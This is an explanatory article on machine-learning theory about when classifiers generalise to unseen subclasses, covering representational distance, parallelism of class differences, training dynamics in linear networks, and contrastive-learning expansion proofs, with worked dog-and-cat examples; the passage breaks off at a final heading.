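# Whether neural networks can generalise to an unseen class because it lies near related classes in their representations

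## What it means for a class to be unseen, and for two classes to be near

Training adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs match the labels people have given to a set of examples. Its developers usually want it to also work on kinds of input that were left out of training. Sometimes it does, and a common explanation is that the network represents the new kind of input close to kinds it was trained on.

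*Beyond Separability*, a theoretical paper by HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a classifier that learns to separate dogs from cats using labelled pictures of only Brittany dogs and Persian cats. It then receives pictures of bulldogs and tabbies. Bulldogs and Brittanys are subclasses, narrower kinds within the class of dogs. If the classifier labels the bulldogs correctly, it has shown transfer, which means using what it learned on one set of classes or tasks on another. Nearness seems an obvious explanation, but researchers use "unseen" for at least four different situations and "similar" for at least three different arrangements, so a result about one can easily be mistaken for a result about another.

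### Representations and how to measure them

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017), a large comparison of methods, used an image encoder that gives 2,048 numbers per picture. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, so there are distances and directions between pictures, as there are between places on a map. Each layer of a network has its own representation, so two classes may be far apart at an early layer and close together at a late one.

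A linear readout is about the simplest classifier one can put on top of an encoder. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. With two classes, such as dogs and cats, this amounts to a flat boundary between them. A weak readout is useful because, as Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) point out in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, a powerful one could memorise where each input lies, and then any encoder that keeps different inputs apart would look well organised.

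The class mean is the average representation of a class's examples. Class means yield a readout with almost no extra work. In the simplest case that HaoChen and colleagues analyse, the readout's weights are the mean of the Brittanys minus the mean of the Persians. The readout classifies a new picture as a dog if its representation points along that difference and as a cat if it points against it.

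Two measures of proximity are standard. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, or vectors, and equals the square root of their summed squared differences. Cosine similarity compares only the vectors' directions. It is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). The two measures can rank pairs differently. The points (1, 1) and (10, 10) are nearer than (1, 0) and (0, 1) by cosine similarity, 1 against 0, but farther apart by Euclidean distance, almost 13 units against about 1.4.

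Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, answers a different question, namely how alike two whole sets of representations are. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it to compare layers and networks whose individual numbers have no common meaning. One passes the same examples through both encoders and puts the results into two tables, X and Y, with a row for each example, then subtracts the average from every column. Within each table separately, one computes how similar every example is to every other. CKA measures how well the two resulting patterns of similarity agree:

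CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it doesn't change if either set of points is rotated as a whole or rescaled evenly. Kornblith and colleagues chose not to make the score unaffected by every invertible linear distortion. They proved that a score with that property would give the same value for all full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as examples.

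A high CKA score does not guarantee that a boundary carries over from one set of points to another, because rotation or reflection leaves the score unchanged. If Y is X with every sign flipped, for example, CKA is 1, yet a readout fitted to the centred points of X gives the opposite answer on every point of Y. Surveys of trained models have also found other faults in the score.

### Four senses of "unseen"

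Bulldogs can be missing from training in several ways. In the set-up of HaoChen and colleagues, only their labels are missing. The encoder first trains on unlabelled pictures of all four breeds, and one then fits the readout with labels for Brittanys and Persians. The encoder learns by contrastive training, which *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes. Random changes such as cropping and recolouring produce two versions of one picture. Training pulls the representations of these versions together and pushes those of randomly chosen pictures apart. The bulldog pictures therefore help to shape the space in which the readout later draws its boundary, even though they have no labels.

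Unlabelled examples can greatly improve accuracy. Xian and colleagues reran one method for recognising animal classes without labelled examples, and it got 80.4% of the answers right. A version that also used unlabelled pictures of the test classes got 94.9% right.

In other studies, the item missing from training is a combination of familiar parts. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) is a study of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. The researchers call a group of pictures that share a style, such as photographs or sketches, a domain. In their example, an encoder trains on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats, and then has to recognise sketches of dogs.

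Even "new combination" is ambiguous, because two combinations can have different steps and do the same thing. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small networks similar to language models on chains of simple operations on strings of letters, such as sorting them or extracting the vowels. Extracting the vowels and then taking the most frequent letter gives the same result as doing these steps in reverse order, whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel. Networks trained only on final outputs seemed to handle new chains well as long as training included an equivalent chain. When the researchers removed the equivalents, accuracy fell to near zero. They conclude that a test case should count as new only if what it does is new, and by that standard many earlier successes become doubtful.

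A class may also be unseen but described, as when a system is trained without pictures of zebras but is given the information that they look like striped horses. In *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer*, Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues (2013) found that recognising unseen classes works much better when a similar class stays in training. Their results were much better when they withheld cats and trucks, leaving dogs in training, than when they withheld cats and dogs.

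The strictest case is a class that is absent from every stage, with no labels, no unlabelled pictures and no description. This is hard to arrange because most experimenters start from an encoder that somebody else trained. Xian and colleagues checked the standard tests for recognising unseen classes and found that many of the "unseen" classes were in ImageNet, the labelled collection used to train the encoder. In AWA1, a widely used set of animal pictures, six of the ten test classes were in ImageNet, including the Persian cat. When the researchers chose new test classes that ImageNet did not contain, the accuracy of one leading method, ALE, dropped from 78.6% to 59.9%.

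Some of that drop may only mean that the new test animals were harder, since the two figures come from different classes. On a set of bird pictures where just one of 50 test classes had overlapped, ALE's score hardly changed (53.2% before, 54.9% after), which fits the leakage explanation. But on a small set of mixed objects where seven of twelve had overlapped, its score rose from 30.9% to 39.7%, so the choice of classes clearly matters too. Within the old tests, all methods did better on the overlapping classes than on the others, which is more direct evidence of leakage. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) also reports lower accuracy on the cleaned tests.

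Results for one kind of unseen class do not carry over to another because training supplies different information in each case. An encoder trained on thousands of unlabelled bulldog pictures could have learned to place them near Brittany pictures. The proof by HaoChen and colleagues assumes that training pairs connect bulldog pictures with Brittany pictures more often than with Persian cat pictures, so it does not cover training without bulldog pictures. For a new combination, training at least includes examples of each part, but this does not help with an entirely new class.

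One also cannot rank the cases by difficulty in advance. Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP was 28.1% accurate on sketches of unfamiliar classes after training on sketches of other classes, and 30.1% accurate after training without any sketches, though one would expect the other sketches to help. They suspected that the model learns a shortcut, assigning any sketch to one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training.

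### Three senses of "similar representations"

In the everyday sense of "near", two classes are near when their representations are a short distance apart. For example, if a network represents bulldogs, which it has not seen, much closer to Brittanys than to Persians, then giving each bulldog the label of the nearest familiar breed will classify it as a dog.

Parallelism concerns directions. Suppose the Persians are at the bottom left of the map with the Brittanys a little to their right, and the tabbies are at the top left with the bulldogs a little to their right. Bulldogs are then much farther from Brittanys than Persians are. Yet the step from cat to dog points the same way at the top of the map as at the bottom, and a vertical line between the lower two classes, extended upwards, also separates the upper two. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) measures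 parallelism as the cosine between the difference of two class means in one setting and the matching difference in another. Its illustrations are squares and circles in red and in blue, and the old example from word representations in which "king" minus "queen" runs parallel to "man" minus "woman". The paper calls this measure abstraction, a term from neuroscience.

Transfer without closeness occurs in practice. Shen and colleagues ran contrastive training on pictures from several domains and found that a simple classifier could identify a picture's domain from its representation with 8% error, compared with 14% for a rival method designed to make domains indistinguishable. The contrastive encoder kept the domains further apart, but a classifier trained on labels from one domain worked about as well in another as the classifiers from rival methods of this kind.

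Representations can have a similar overall structure without being parallel, as the sign-flip above suggests. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026), researchers fitted a linear readout to recordings of brain activity to tell whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right. They then applied it to activity that encoded the positions of two prey in the same task. It scored 0.73 for the prey the person had chosen and 0.32 for the other, where chance is 0.5. A score that far below chance means that the readout still separated left from right for the other prey, but with the direction reversed.

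In the last sense, shared computation, two classes are near if the network produces their representations through the same steps. Different steps can produce identical representations, so comparing the representations can't show whether the computation is shared. The difference matters when the network has to do something for one class that it has only learned to do for the other.

Closeness in a network's last layer can coexist with almost total failure on unseen classes, as Kempf and colleagues found with quickdraw, a collection of very rough doodles. When they removed all mention of style from the captions, the final representations of doodles moved into line with those of other pictures. The model then recognised 46.2% of doodles from classes it had met as doodles, but only 0.7% of those from classes it had met only in other styles, down from 1.7% before the change. Within the network,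 doodles shared fewer of the important neurons with other domains and had less similar circuits, which are chains of connected neurons that carry out a particular computation (0.218 against 0.268 on the researchers' scale of similarity). They think the network had built a partly separate route for doodles, which could not draw on what it had learned elsewhere. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation over a handful of domains, and doodles are odd in other ways too.

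### The claim that training must cover every kind of case

A sceptic about the bulldog example will say that networks can handle only what their training covered, a claim that has a strong and a weak form.

In the strong form, training must include examples of every kind of case that the system will later face, including every breed in every style. Some classical theory makes similar assumptions. HaoChen and colleagues note that older guarantees for moving a classifier between domains assumed that the two domains overlap, or that no kind of input is vastly more common in one than in the other. The proofs relied on these assumptions, but they do not establish that transfer fails without them. The strong form is also ambiguous about whether the examples must be labelled. If a classifier recognises bulldogs after its encoder has trained on unlabelled bulldogs, this refutes the claim that training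 needs labels for every class, but not the claim that it needs examples.

The weak form, which Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) call compositional support in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, requires every value that a component takes in testing to occur somewhere in training, though not in every combination. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, but one of the training schemes that Uselis and colleagues study uses only eleven of them, a starting case plus one case for each attribute changed on its own.

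Whether bulldogs count as covered in this weak sense depends on the list of parts. If short muzzles, heavy shoulders and drooping ears all occur on other animals in the training set, a bulldog is a new combination of familiar parts. If the bulldog's face counts as a single part, that part is missing from the training set. Wiedemer and colleagues class this as a different problem, which they call interpolation if the missing value falls within the range of familiar values and extrapolation if it falls outside. There is no agreed list of parts for photographs, so the weak form is hard to test on them.

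Artificial tasks avoid the difficulty because the experimenter decides what the parts are. They also show that training can cover a test to a greater or lesser degree. Pruthi and colleagues measured how much the positions and pairings of the operations differed between training and testing. Accuracy fell steadily as the difference grew, even though the operations themselves were the same.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, draw a sharp boundary instead. If two fragments of input have always led to the same output in the same context, a learner may swap one for the other, and an input is covered if such swaps connect it to a training example. In a task with 50 symbols, accuracy on uncovered inputs stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long training went on. But the task used random lookup tables, so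 no method could work out an entry it had never been given. Chang and colleagues therefore treat the boundary as a limit on pattern matching alone. They suggest that a network might get past it by using general properties of the task or a single operation that recurs in several places, both of which they deliberately kept out of their experiment.

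## The geometry: when a boundary learned on some subclasses holds for another

A readout fitted to separate Brittany dogs from Persian cats may also separate bulldogs from tabbies, depending on where the encoder places the four groups. Yang and colleagues derived a short formula for how often the readout will be wrong.

### The error of a readout in a new setting

Their readout, the one built from class means, uses a unit vector w pointing from the mean of the Persians towards the mean of the Brittanys. In the new setting, the class difference u runs from the mean of the tabbies to the mean of the bulldogs. Subtracting the midpoint of these two new means from every new example before applying the readout centres the bulldogs on +u/2 and the tabbies on −u/2.

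An animal's score is how far it lies along w. Since the cosine between w and u is the parallelism, α, the bulldogs score α‖u‖/2 on average and the tabbies −α‖u‖/2, where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Individual animals scatter around these averages. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a bulldog gets the wrong label when scatter carries its score below zero, which is α‖u‖/(2σ) standard deviations below the average. Tabbies go wrong equally often in the other direction, so

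error ≈ Φ(−(‖u‖/2σ) · α)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

When the new class means are four standard deviations apart (‖u‖/σ = 4), the error is 2.3% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. At α = −0.5 it is 84%, because the readout points partly the wrong way. The error also depends on the distance between the means. If they are eight standard deviations apart, the error is only 2.3% at α = 0.5.

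The readout for the positions of prey did worse than chance in this way, and so did one in monkeys. Yang and colleagues used recordings from the visual cortex of macaques viewing boats, tables, fruits and animals. They fitted a readout to tell things with limbs from things without, using either tables and boats or animals and fruits, and tested it on the other pair. Its average accuracy across the two tests was 37% in V4, an earlier visual area, and 60% in IT, a later one. Parallelism was also much higher in IT, by 0.68.

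*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a paper about detecting answers that a language model has made up, provides an outside check. For each data set, the paper took the difference between the mean representations of made-up answers and other answers. The cosine between two data sets' differences predicted how well a readout trained on one worked on the other (a correlation of 0.86). But this correlation comes from only six transfers, which may involve as few as three distinct cosines, since the cosine is the same in both directions. The cosines were also small, averaging between 0.10 and 0.13 in absolute value, so the data sets covered only the low end of the scale.

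### Why distance drops out

The formula does not include the distance between the old setting and the new one. A two-dimensional example shows why. Each breed has a spread of 1 in every direction. The Brittanys centre on (2, 0) and the Persians on (−2, 0), so the readout depends only on the first coordinate.

If the bulldogs are instead at (2, 20) and the tabbies at (−2, 20), the bulldogs are 20 units from the Brittanys, but the difference between the new breeds is (4, 0), the same as between the old ones. Parallelism is 1, and the readout has a 2.3% error rate, the same as on the breeds it was fitted to.

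Next, move the bulldogs to (0, 2) and the tabbies to (0, −2). The bulldogs are now just 2.8 units from the Brittanys. The new difference is (0, 4), at right angles to the old one. The old readout does not use the second coordinate, so both breeds score zero on average and it does no better than chance. The encoder still separates the two breeds, since a readout fitted to them would again make only 2.3% errors.

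These bulldogs are just as close to the Persians, so there was no reason to expect nearness to help. A more exact version of the idea compares the two distances. When a readout's boundary runs halfway between two class means, a point falls on the dog side exactly when it is closer to the Brittany mean than to the Persian mean, however large the distances are. The distant bulldogs pass this test, at 20 units from the Brittanys and 20.4 from the Persians.

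### Where proximity does matter

These results relied on subtracting the midpoint of the new classes. In the examples so far, that made no difference to the readout because the midpoints lay on the old boundary. Suppose instead that the distant pair sits 3 units further to the right, with bulldogs at (5, 20) and tabbies at (1, 20). Parallelism is still 1, but without re-centring, the old readout labels nearly every bulldog correctly and labels 84% of the tabbies as dogs. With equal numbers of each, the error is about 42%. A shift of 1 unit would give an error of 8%, and a shift of 2 units would give 25%.

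Proximity gives some protection here, because the shift across the boundary can't be larger than the distance between the old midpoint and the new one. If the midpoints are within 1 unit, parallelism is 1 and the new means are 4 units apart, the error can't exceed 8%. There is no such guarantee when the midpoints are far apart, but the distance doesn't necessarily increase the error, because the displacement may run along the boundary.

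*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) tests this effect using an encoder trained contrastively on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers built a fixed classifier from the encoder's class means and tested it on corrupted versions of the pictures. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the corruption moved the class means away from their original positions. The experiment supports the point about shifts but does not test new subclasses, because the corrupted pictures came from the same ten classes.

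A shift can also stop a readout from transferring when it otherwise would. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) trained a readout on prompts that included a persona to distinguish several kinds of sycophancy, a language model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. On prompts without a persona, the readout was at chance at every layer. The researchers then standardised each group of prompts separately, subtracting the group's average from every number in the representation and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy rose well above chance, though transfer was still only partial. Subtracting an average moves the points without rotating them, so any rotation caused by the personas would have remained.

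Re-centring also leaves differences of scale in place. These matter little when only the sign of a readout's score is used, but more when the readout has to predict an amount. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tests the prediction of amounts on DINOv3, an image encoder, with readouts moved between two visual styles. After the researchers centred each style, the readouts' predictions correlated with the true values at 0.38 in one direction of transfer and 0.53 in the other, against 0.10 or less for an untrained encoder. However, the sizes of the predictions were far off. Even after the researchers rescaled them using half of the new style's data, the readouts explained only 16% and 31% of the variation.

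Re-centring also needs data that may not be available. With labels for the new pictures, one could find the midpoint of the bulldog and tabby means, but one could also fit a new readout. Without labels, one can use the average of all the new pictures, which equals the midpoint only if both breeds are equally common. If bulldogs make up 90% of the batch, the average lies close to the bulldog mean, and in the example with means 4 units apart the error after centring is about 31%. If the batch contains only bulldogs, centring puts their mean on the boundary, and the readout does no better than chance. If the first bulldog arrives alone, there is no batch to average, and the readout works only if the shift is small.

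### How parallelism develops during training

Yang and colleagues also worked out when training makes differences parallel. In their example of red and blue squares and circles, the mean of each class is a sum of four parts:

- a part common to all of them
- a shape part, S, added for squares and subtracted for circles
- a colour part, added for red and subtracted for blue
- an interaction part, I, added for red squares and blue circles and subtracted for the other two

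The difference between square and circle is then 2(S + I) among red shapes and 2(S − I) among blue ones. Without an interaction the two are identical. If S and I are at right angles, the cosine between the two differences works out as

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = ‖I‖²/‖S‖²

So ν measures how much the direction for shape depends on colour, relative to how much of it is shared. One can calculate it for the raw inputs (νx) and for the targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce (νy). For a linear network with one hidden layer, the parallelism in that layer approaches

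α∞ = (1 − √(νxνy)) / (1 + √(νxνy))

as training goes on. With νx = 0.39 and νy = 0.08, values from one of the paper's simulations, √(νxνy) is 0.177 and α∞ is 0.70. The raw inputs on their own have a parallelism of 0.44 and the targets 0.85, so the network ends up in between.

Late in training, the strength of each part in the hidden layer, measured as squared length, grows as the square root of the product of time, the part's strength in the inputs and its strength in the targets. The ratio of interaction to shape therefore settles at √(νx νy).

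If either ratio is zero, parallelism is perfect. Targets often have νy = 0, for example when the network gives one yes-or-no answer for shape and another for colour. But if each of the four combinations has its own label, as when a classifier has to name the breed, the shape and interaction parts of the targets are equally strong, so νy is 1 and the same inputs lead to an α∞ of only 0.23. By this law, an encoder that learned "dog or cat" would give more parallel differences than one that learned a separate name for each breed.

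Separate yes-or-no labels have the same effect beyond linear networks. In *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) proved that networks with one nonlinear hidden layer have parallel representations whenever their training objective reaches its lowest possible value. The proof allows any number of yes-or-no labels, but it does not cover the path that training takes towards that value.

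Good performance on the training classes does not establish parallelism. Wang and colleagues note that four classes at the corners of a tetrahedron have a parallelism near zero, yet a linear readout fitted to all four can still recover both labels. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that the hidden points of a two-layer linear network can even be rearranged into the outline of an elephant without changing the function the network computes.

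### Depth, starting weights and nonlinearity

Adding hidden layers makes the arrangement of the last one more like that of the targets. In a linear network with L hidden layers, the final ratio of interaction to shape is νx^(1/(L + 1)) · νy^(L/(L + 1)). With the values above, going from one hidden layer to four raises the final parallelism from 0.70 to 0.80, and it can never exceed the targets' 0.85. Extra layers help only if the targets are more parallel than the inputs. With a separate label for each combination, they would lower the parallelism.

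The size of the starting weights affects the path but not the end point. When the weights start small, each part at first grows exponentially. As long as νxνy is below 1, shape grows faster than interaction, and parallelism can rise above its final value before falling back to it. The smaller the starting weights, the closer the peak comes to 1 and the longer it lasts. With very large starting weights there is almost no peak. A network stopped partway through training can therefore have more parallel representations than the same network trained for much longer.

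Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on small nonlinear image networks, using computer-drawn red and blue cubes and spheres. Peak parallelism was lower when the starting weights were larger. Final parallelism was higher in networks with more layers, and within an eight-block network it rose from early layers to late ones. In another small network, parallelism rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

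Most networks apply a nonlinear function after each weighted sum. ReLU, a common choice, turns negative numbers into zero, while tanh and erf are S-shaped curves. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, found that tanh networks tend to take on the structure of their targets, whereas ReLU networks keep more of the structure of their inputs. According to the newer theory, this is because erf networks behave much like linear ones if the curve is gentle, but the inputs matter more in ReLU networks. Even with νy = 0, which guarantees perfect parallelism in a linear network, a ReLU network reaches it only if νx is at most 1. As νx grows very large, parallelism tends to −1, meaning that the direction from circle to square among red shapes is the reverse of the direction among blue ones.

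The nonlinear function also has an immediate effect. Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, applying erf or ReLU to a layer's numbers usually makes them less parallel and never makes them more so.

### Tests on DINOv3 and Gemma 4

That last result suggests that removing one nonlinear function from a trained model and reading the representation just after that point could give better readouts. Yang and colleagues did this in DINOv3 with the red and blue shapes, one layer at a time. Parallelism for shape rose or stayed the same in all 24 layers.

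They also tried it in the last layer of Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, using 80 translated word pairs, such as "water" and "agua", for each of 18 language pairs. They measured parallelism as the average cosine between the differences of individual word pairs. It rose for all 18 language pairs, from an average of 0.207 to 0.242. They then fitted a readout to tell the two languages in each pair apart on 40 word pairs and tested it on the other 40. Average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and it fell only for the French and Spanish pair, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

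A parallelism of about 0.2 is compatible with 94% accuracy because it is a cosine between the differences for single word pairs. Much of each difference is peculiar to its word, and averaging over pairs removes most of that. If the peculiarities are independent, a cosine of 0.207 between single pairs corresponds to about 0.91 between averages over 40 pairs, which is closer to what the error formula uses. The gain in accuracy is small, and the test words came from the same lists as the training words. The experiment is therefore better evidence that nonlinear functions weaken parallelism than that parallelism lets a readout generalise to a very different setting.

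### What the assumptions exclude

The error formula needs only two class means in each setting, a readout that points along the difference between the old means, scores that roughly follow a bell curve, and re-centring. A readout fitted in another way may point in a different direction, in which case the relevant cosine is between that direction and the difference between the new means.

The account of training assumes much more. It starts from linear networks, whose layers only take weighted sums, so a stack of them can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. Researchers accept this limit because they can work out exactly how such networks learn. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that linear networks still go through plateaus and sudden improvements during training. Yang and colleagues also assume that the final readout is always the best one for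 the current representation. In their simulations, this assumption distorted the early part of training but made little difference later. They extended the theory to nonlinear networks with one very wide hidden layer, but not to deep ones.

The theory also assumes two yes-or-no factors, equal numbers of examples in all four classes, and a symmetry that makes the class difference equally long in both settings. The symmetry rules out cases where a distinction is fainter in one setting, as the difference between dogs and cats might be in rough doodles. Breeds also do not form a grid as colours and shapes do. There is no natural reason to pair bulldogs with tabbies rather than with Siamese cats, yet the parallelism depends on which pair is chosen.

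The most important restriction is that the encoder trains on all four classes, with targets for each. Only the readout is trained without the blue shapes. The proof by Wang and colleagues has the same restriction, since it assumes that every combination of labels is equally common in training. These results therefore explain how classes the encoder has learned about become parallel, but not where it will put a class whose labels or pictures it never had. HaoChen and colleagues study the case of missing labels.

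## Proofs that a weak relation between subclasses can be enough

Contrastive training uses no labels, so an encoder can learn that bulldogs are related to Brittanys only from the pairs of pictures that training pulls together. HaoChen and colleagues treat these pairs as the edges of a graph. They prove that a readout fitted to Brittanys and Persians also works on bulldogs and tabbies if the graph links bulldogs more strongly to Brittanys than to Persians, even when both links are very weak.

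### The graph of positive pairs

Each node of the graph is a randomly cropped and recoloured picture. The tie between two nodes is the probability that training draws them as a positive pair, meaning two altered versions of one original. Pictures of one breed form a cluster, and most ties stay inside it. Some ties link different breeds because crops can be very tight. Shen and colleagues mention crops that keep only 8% of a picture, and a patch of white fur that small from a bulldog may look just like one from a Brittany. The expansion from bulldogs to Brittanys is the share of the bulldogs' ties that lead to Brittanys.

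The contrastive loss in the proof has two terms, the average squared distance between the representations of a positive pair and a penalty that keeps the encoder from giving every picture the same representation. With k numbers per picture, the best possible encoder for this loss keeps only the k strongest patterns in the graph.

### A case with four breeds

Shen and colleagues worked out a small case exactly, using sketches and photographs of clocks and butterflies. The same calculation applies to the four breeds if each breed is a single node. Brittanys and Persians, which have labels, are the source domain, and bulldogs and tabbies are the target domain. Suppose that a picture's ties divide up like this:

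- a = 0.90 to its own breed
- b = 0.03 to the same class in the other domain (Brittany and bulldog, Persian and tabby)
- c = 0.06 to the other class in the same domain (Brittany and Persian, bulldog and tabby)
- d = 0.01 to the other class in the other domain (Brittany and tabby, Persian and bulldog)

A pattern gives each breed a value of +1 or −1. In the class pattern, dogs get +1 and cats get −1. The pattern's strength can be found by averaging the values of a breed's partners, weighted by the ties. For a Brittany, this gives 0.90 + 0.03 − 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.86. For a cat, it gives −0.86, so one step along the graph multiplies the whole pattern by 0.86. This factor is the pattern's eigenvalue.

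| Pattern | Brittanys | Persians | Bulldogs | Tabbies | Eigenvalue | Value | Value with b and d swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | a + b + c + d | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | a − b + c − d | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | a + b − c − d | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Interaction | + | − | − | + | a − b − c + d | 0.82 | 0.86 |

An encoder with three dimensions keeps the constant, domain and class patterns. The constant is the same for every breed, so only two coordinates distinguish them, ±√0.92 for domain and ±√0.86 for class. The steps from Persians to Brittanys and from tabbies to bulldogs both change only the class coordinate, so parallelism is 1, and the readout classifies every bulldog and tabby correctly. Yet the Brittanys are slightly closer to the Persians (1.85) than to the bulldogs (1.92), because b is smaller than c.

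If b and d are swapped, bulldogs have stronger ties to Persians than to Brittanys, and the encoder keeps the interaction pattern instead of the class pattern. The two patterns are identical among Brittanys and Persians, so the readout fits the source labels perfectly. They have opposite signs in the target, so the readout classifies every bulldog as a cat and every tabby as a dog, an error that can't be detected from the labelled data.

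The class eigenvalue exceeds the interaction eigenvalue by 2(b − d). c cancels out, so the outcome depends on whether b is larger than d. The number of dimensions also matters, because a fourth would bring the interaction pattern back at nearly the strength of the class pattern and reduce parallelism from 1 to about 0.02. The readout would still be right here, because all pictures of a breed share one point. With any realistic scatter, its accuracy would be close to chance, according to the error formula from the geometry section.

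### The theorem

Real breeds are not single points, and their ties are not so symmetrical. HaoChen and colleagues make three assumptions about the graph:

- No picture has more than a small share ε of its ties outside its own cluster.
- Clusters hold together. Any group of pictures that makes up at most half of a cluster has at least a share γ of its ties with the rest of that cluster.
- Every target picture has at least a share ρ of its ties with its own class in the source. This ρ must be at least eight times the largest share that any target picture has with a different source class, and at least 8ε².

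The last assumption, called relative expansion, allows a weak relation to be enough. If at most one tie in a thousand leaves a cluster, then 8ε² is eight in a million. A bulldog picture could then have as few as eight ties in a million with Brittanys, provided it had no more than one in a million with Persians.

The readout's weights are the source class means multiplied t − 1 times by a matrix Σ, called a preconditioner, which records how strongly the representation varies in each direction across all the unlabelled pictures. With t = 1 the means are unchanged, and larger values of t give more weight to directions in which the representations vary a lot. In the four-dimensional version of the breed example, the cosine between the readout and the bulldog-tabby difference rises from 0.02 at t = 1 to 0.05 at t = 2 and 0.23 at t = 10.

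For r classes, an encoder with at least twice as many dimensions as there are clusters, and t = ρ/(8ε²), the theorem is

target error ≤ C · r/(ε²γ⁴) · exp(−C′ργ²/ε²)

It also requires that the target isn't vastly rarer than the source. The values of the constants C and C′ are unstated, so the formula can't predict accuracy on a particular data set, but it does show how the error scales. If clusters hold together well, the error is small once ρ is far above ε² log(r/ε), even if ρ is tiny.

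The theorem does not cover the four-breed example, because b is only three times d and is less than 8ε² = 0.08. The result for that example follows from the direct calculation.

The proof is easiest to follow for an encoder large enough to represent every pattern. The inner product of two representations (the sum of the products of matching numbers) is then proportional to the tie between the two pictures. Under the plain class-mean readout, a bulldog's score is its total tie to Brittanys minus its total tie to Persians. The proof assumes this difference is positive, and the label depends only on the score's sign, so the readout labels the bulldog a dog.

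Real encoders have far fewer dimensions, and discarding the other patterns can distort the inner products by more than the ties between breeds. The preconditioner deals with this by replacing each tie with the chance of getting from one picture to the other in t random steps along the graph. Every step shrinks a discarded pattern by its eigenvalue, so the distortion soon fades. The proof must then show that a walk starting from a bulldog is still more likely to end among Brittanys than among Persians. This limits how large t can be, because the end point of a long walk hardly depends on where it started. In the four-breed example, the difference between the two probabilities is 2 percentage points after one step, about 5 after six steps and almost nothing after fifty.

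Relative expansion is a demanding condition because it must hold for every target picture. HaoChen and colleagues also prove a version in which it need only hold on average over each cluster. Let τ be the factor by which the average ties to the right source class exceed both those to the wrong ones and ε². The bound then falls in proportion to 1/τ, whereas in the stricter version it falls exponentially. The averaged version also requires each cluster to hold together, because otherwise some group of bulldog pictures might have no ties to anything else, and the source labels would not help the readout classify them.

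### Tests on benchmarks

HaoChen and colleagues tested the readout on Living-17 and Entity-30, two ImageNet benchmarks with broad classes whose subclasses differ between source and target. An ordinary linear readout fitted to the source classified 54.7% of target pictures correctly on Living-17 and 46.4% on Entity-30. Plain class means raised accuracy to 67.4% and 62.3%, and one multiplication by Σ raised it further to 72.0% and 65.1%. The class-mean readout was less accurate than the ordinary one on the source, so the ordinary readout had presumably used details that did not carry over to the target. These results are good evidence for the readout, but they do not test whether the graph meets the assumptions.

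Shen and colleagues tried to measure the ties. They trained classifiers to tell two groups of altered pictures apart and used the error rate as a stand-in for the tie between the groups. On Living-17, the error was 36.6% for the same class in different domains (b), 21.4% for different classes in the same domain (c) and 19.6% when both differed (d). On DomainNet, which has pictures in several styles, the errors were 27.4%, 32.9% and 25.1%, in the same order. On both datasets b exceeds d, as the proofs require, but only slightly on DomainNet. When they fine-tuned a CLIP model as the classifier, the DomainNet errors fell to 4.6%, 1.4% and 0.5%, making b larger than c. Because error rates don't directly measure the strength of the ties, we can't tell from these figures whether real data meet the factor of eight.

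The ratios b/d and c/d accounted for 78% of the variation in accuracy gains across 12 pairs of DomainNet styles, with b/d contributing most. Because that result fits two parameters to only 12 points, an experiment that changed the connections between domains is more convincing. It limited contrastive training to the Living-17 pictures that a classifier could most confidently assign to one domain, which removed the pictures that bridge the two. Target accuracy was consistently lower than after training on random subsets of the same size.

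There is also evidence against taking the theorem too literally. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) compared readouts on the same contrastive representations across eight data sets. Readouts fitted to source labels did clearly worse on the target than readouts fitted to target labels. The representations contained the class information, but fitting to source labels did not find the right direction.

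Their explanation is that cropping and recolouring do not hide every misleading clue. Suppose that all the Brittanys are on grass and all the Persians on sofas, while bulldogs and tabbies appear on either. The background then predicts the source labels perfectly but is no help with the target labels. In a simplified model of this kind, Garg and colleagues proved that contrastive training can strengthen the reliable feature relative to the misleading one while leaving both in place, so a readout fitted to the source still uses both.

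### What other proofs assume

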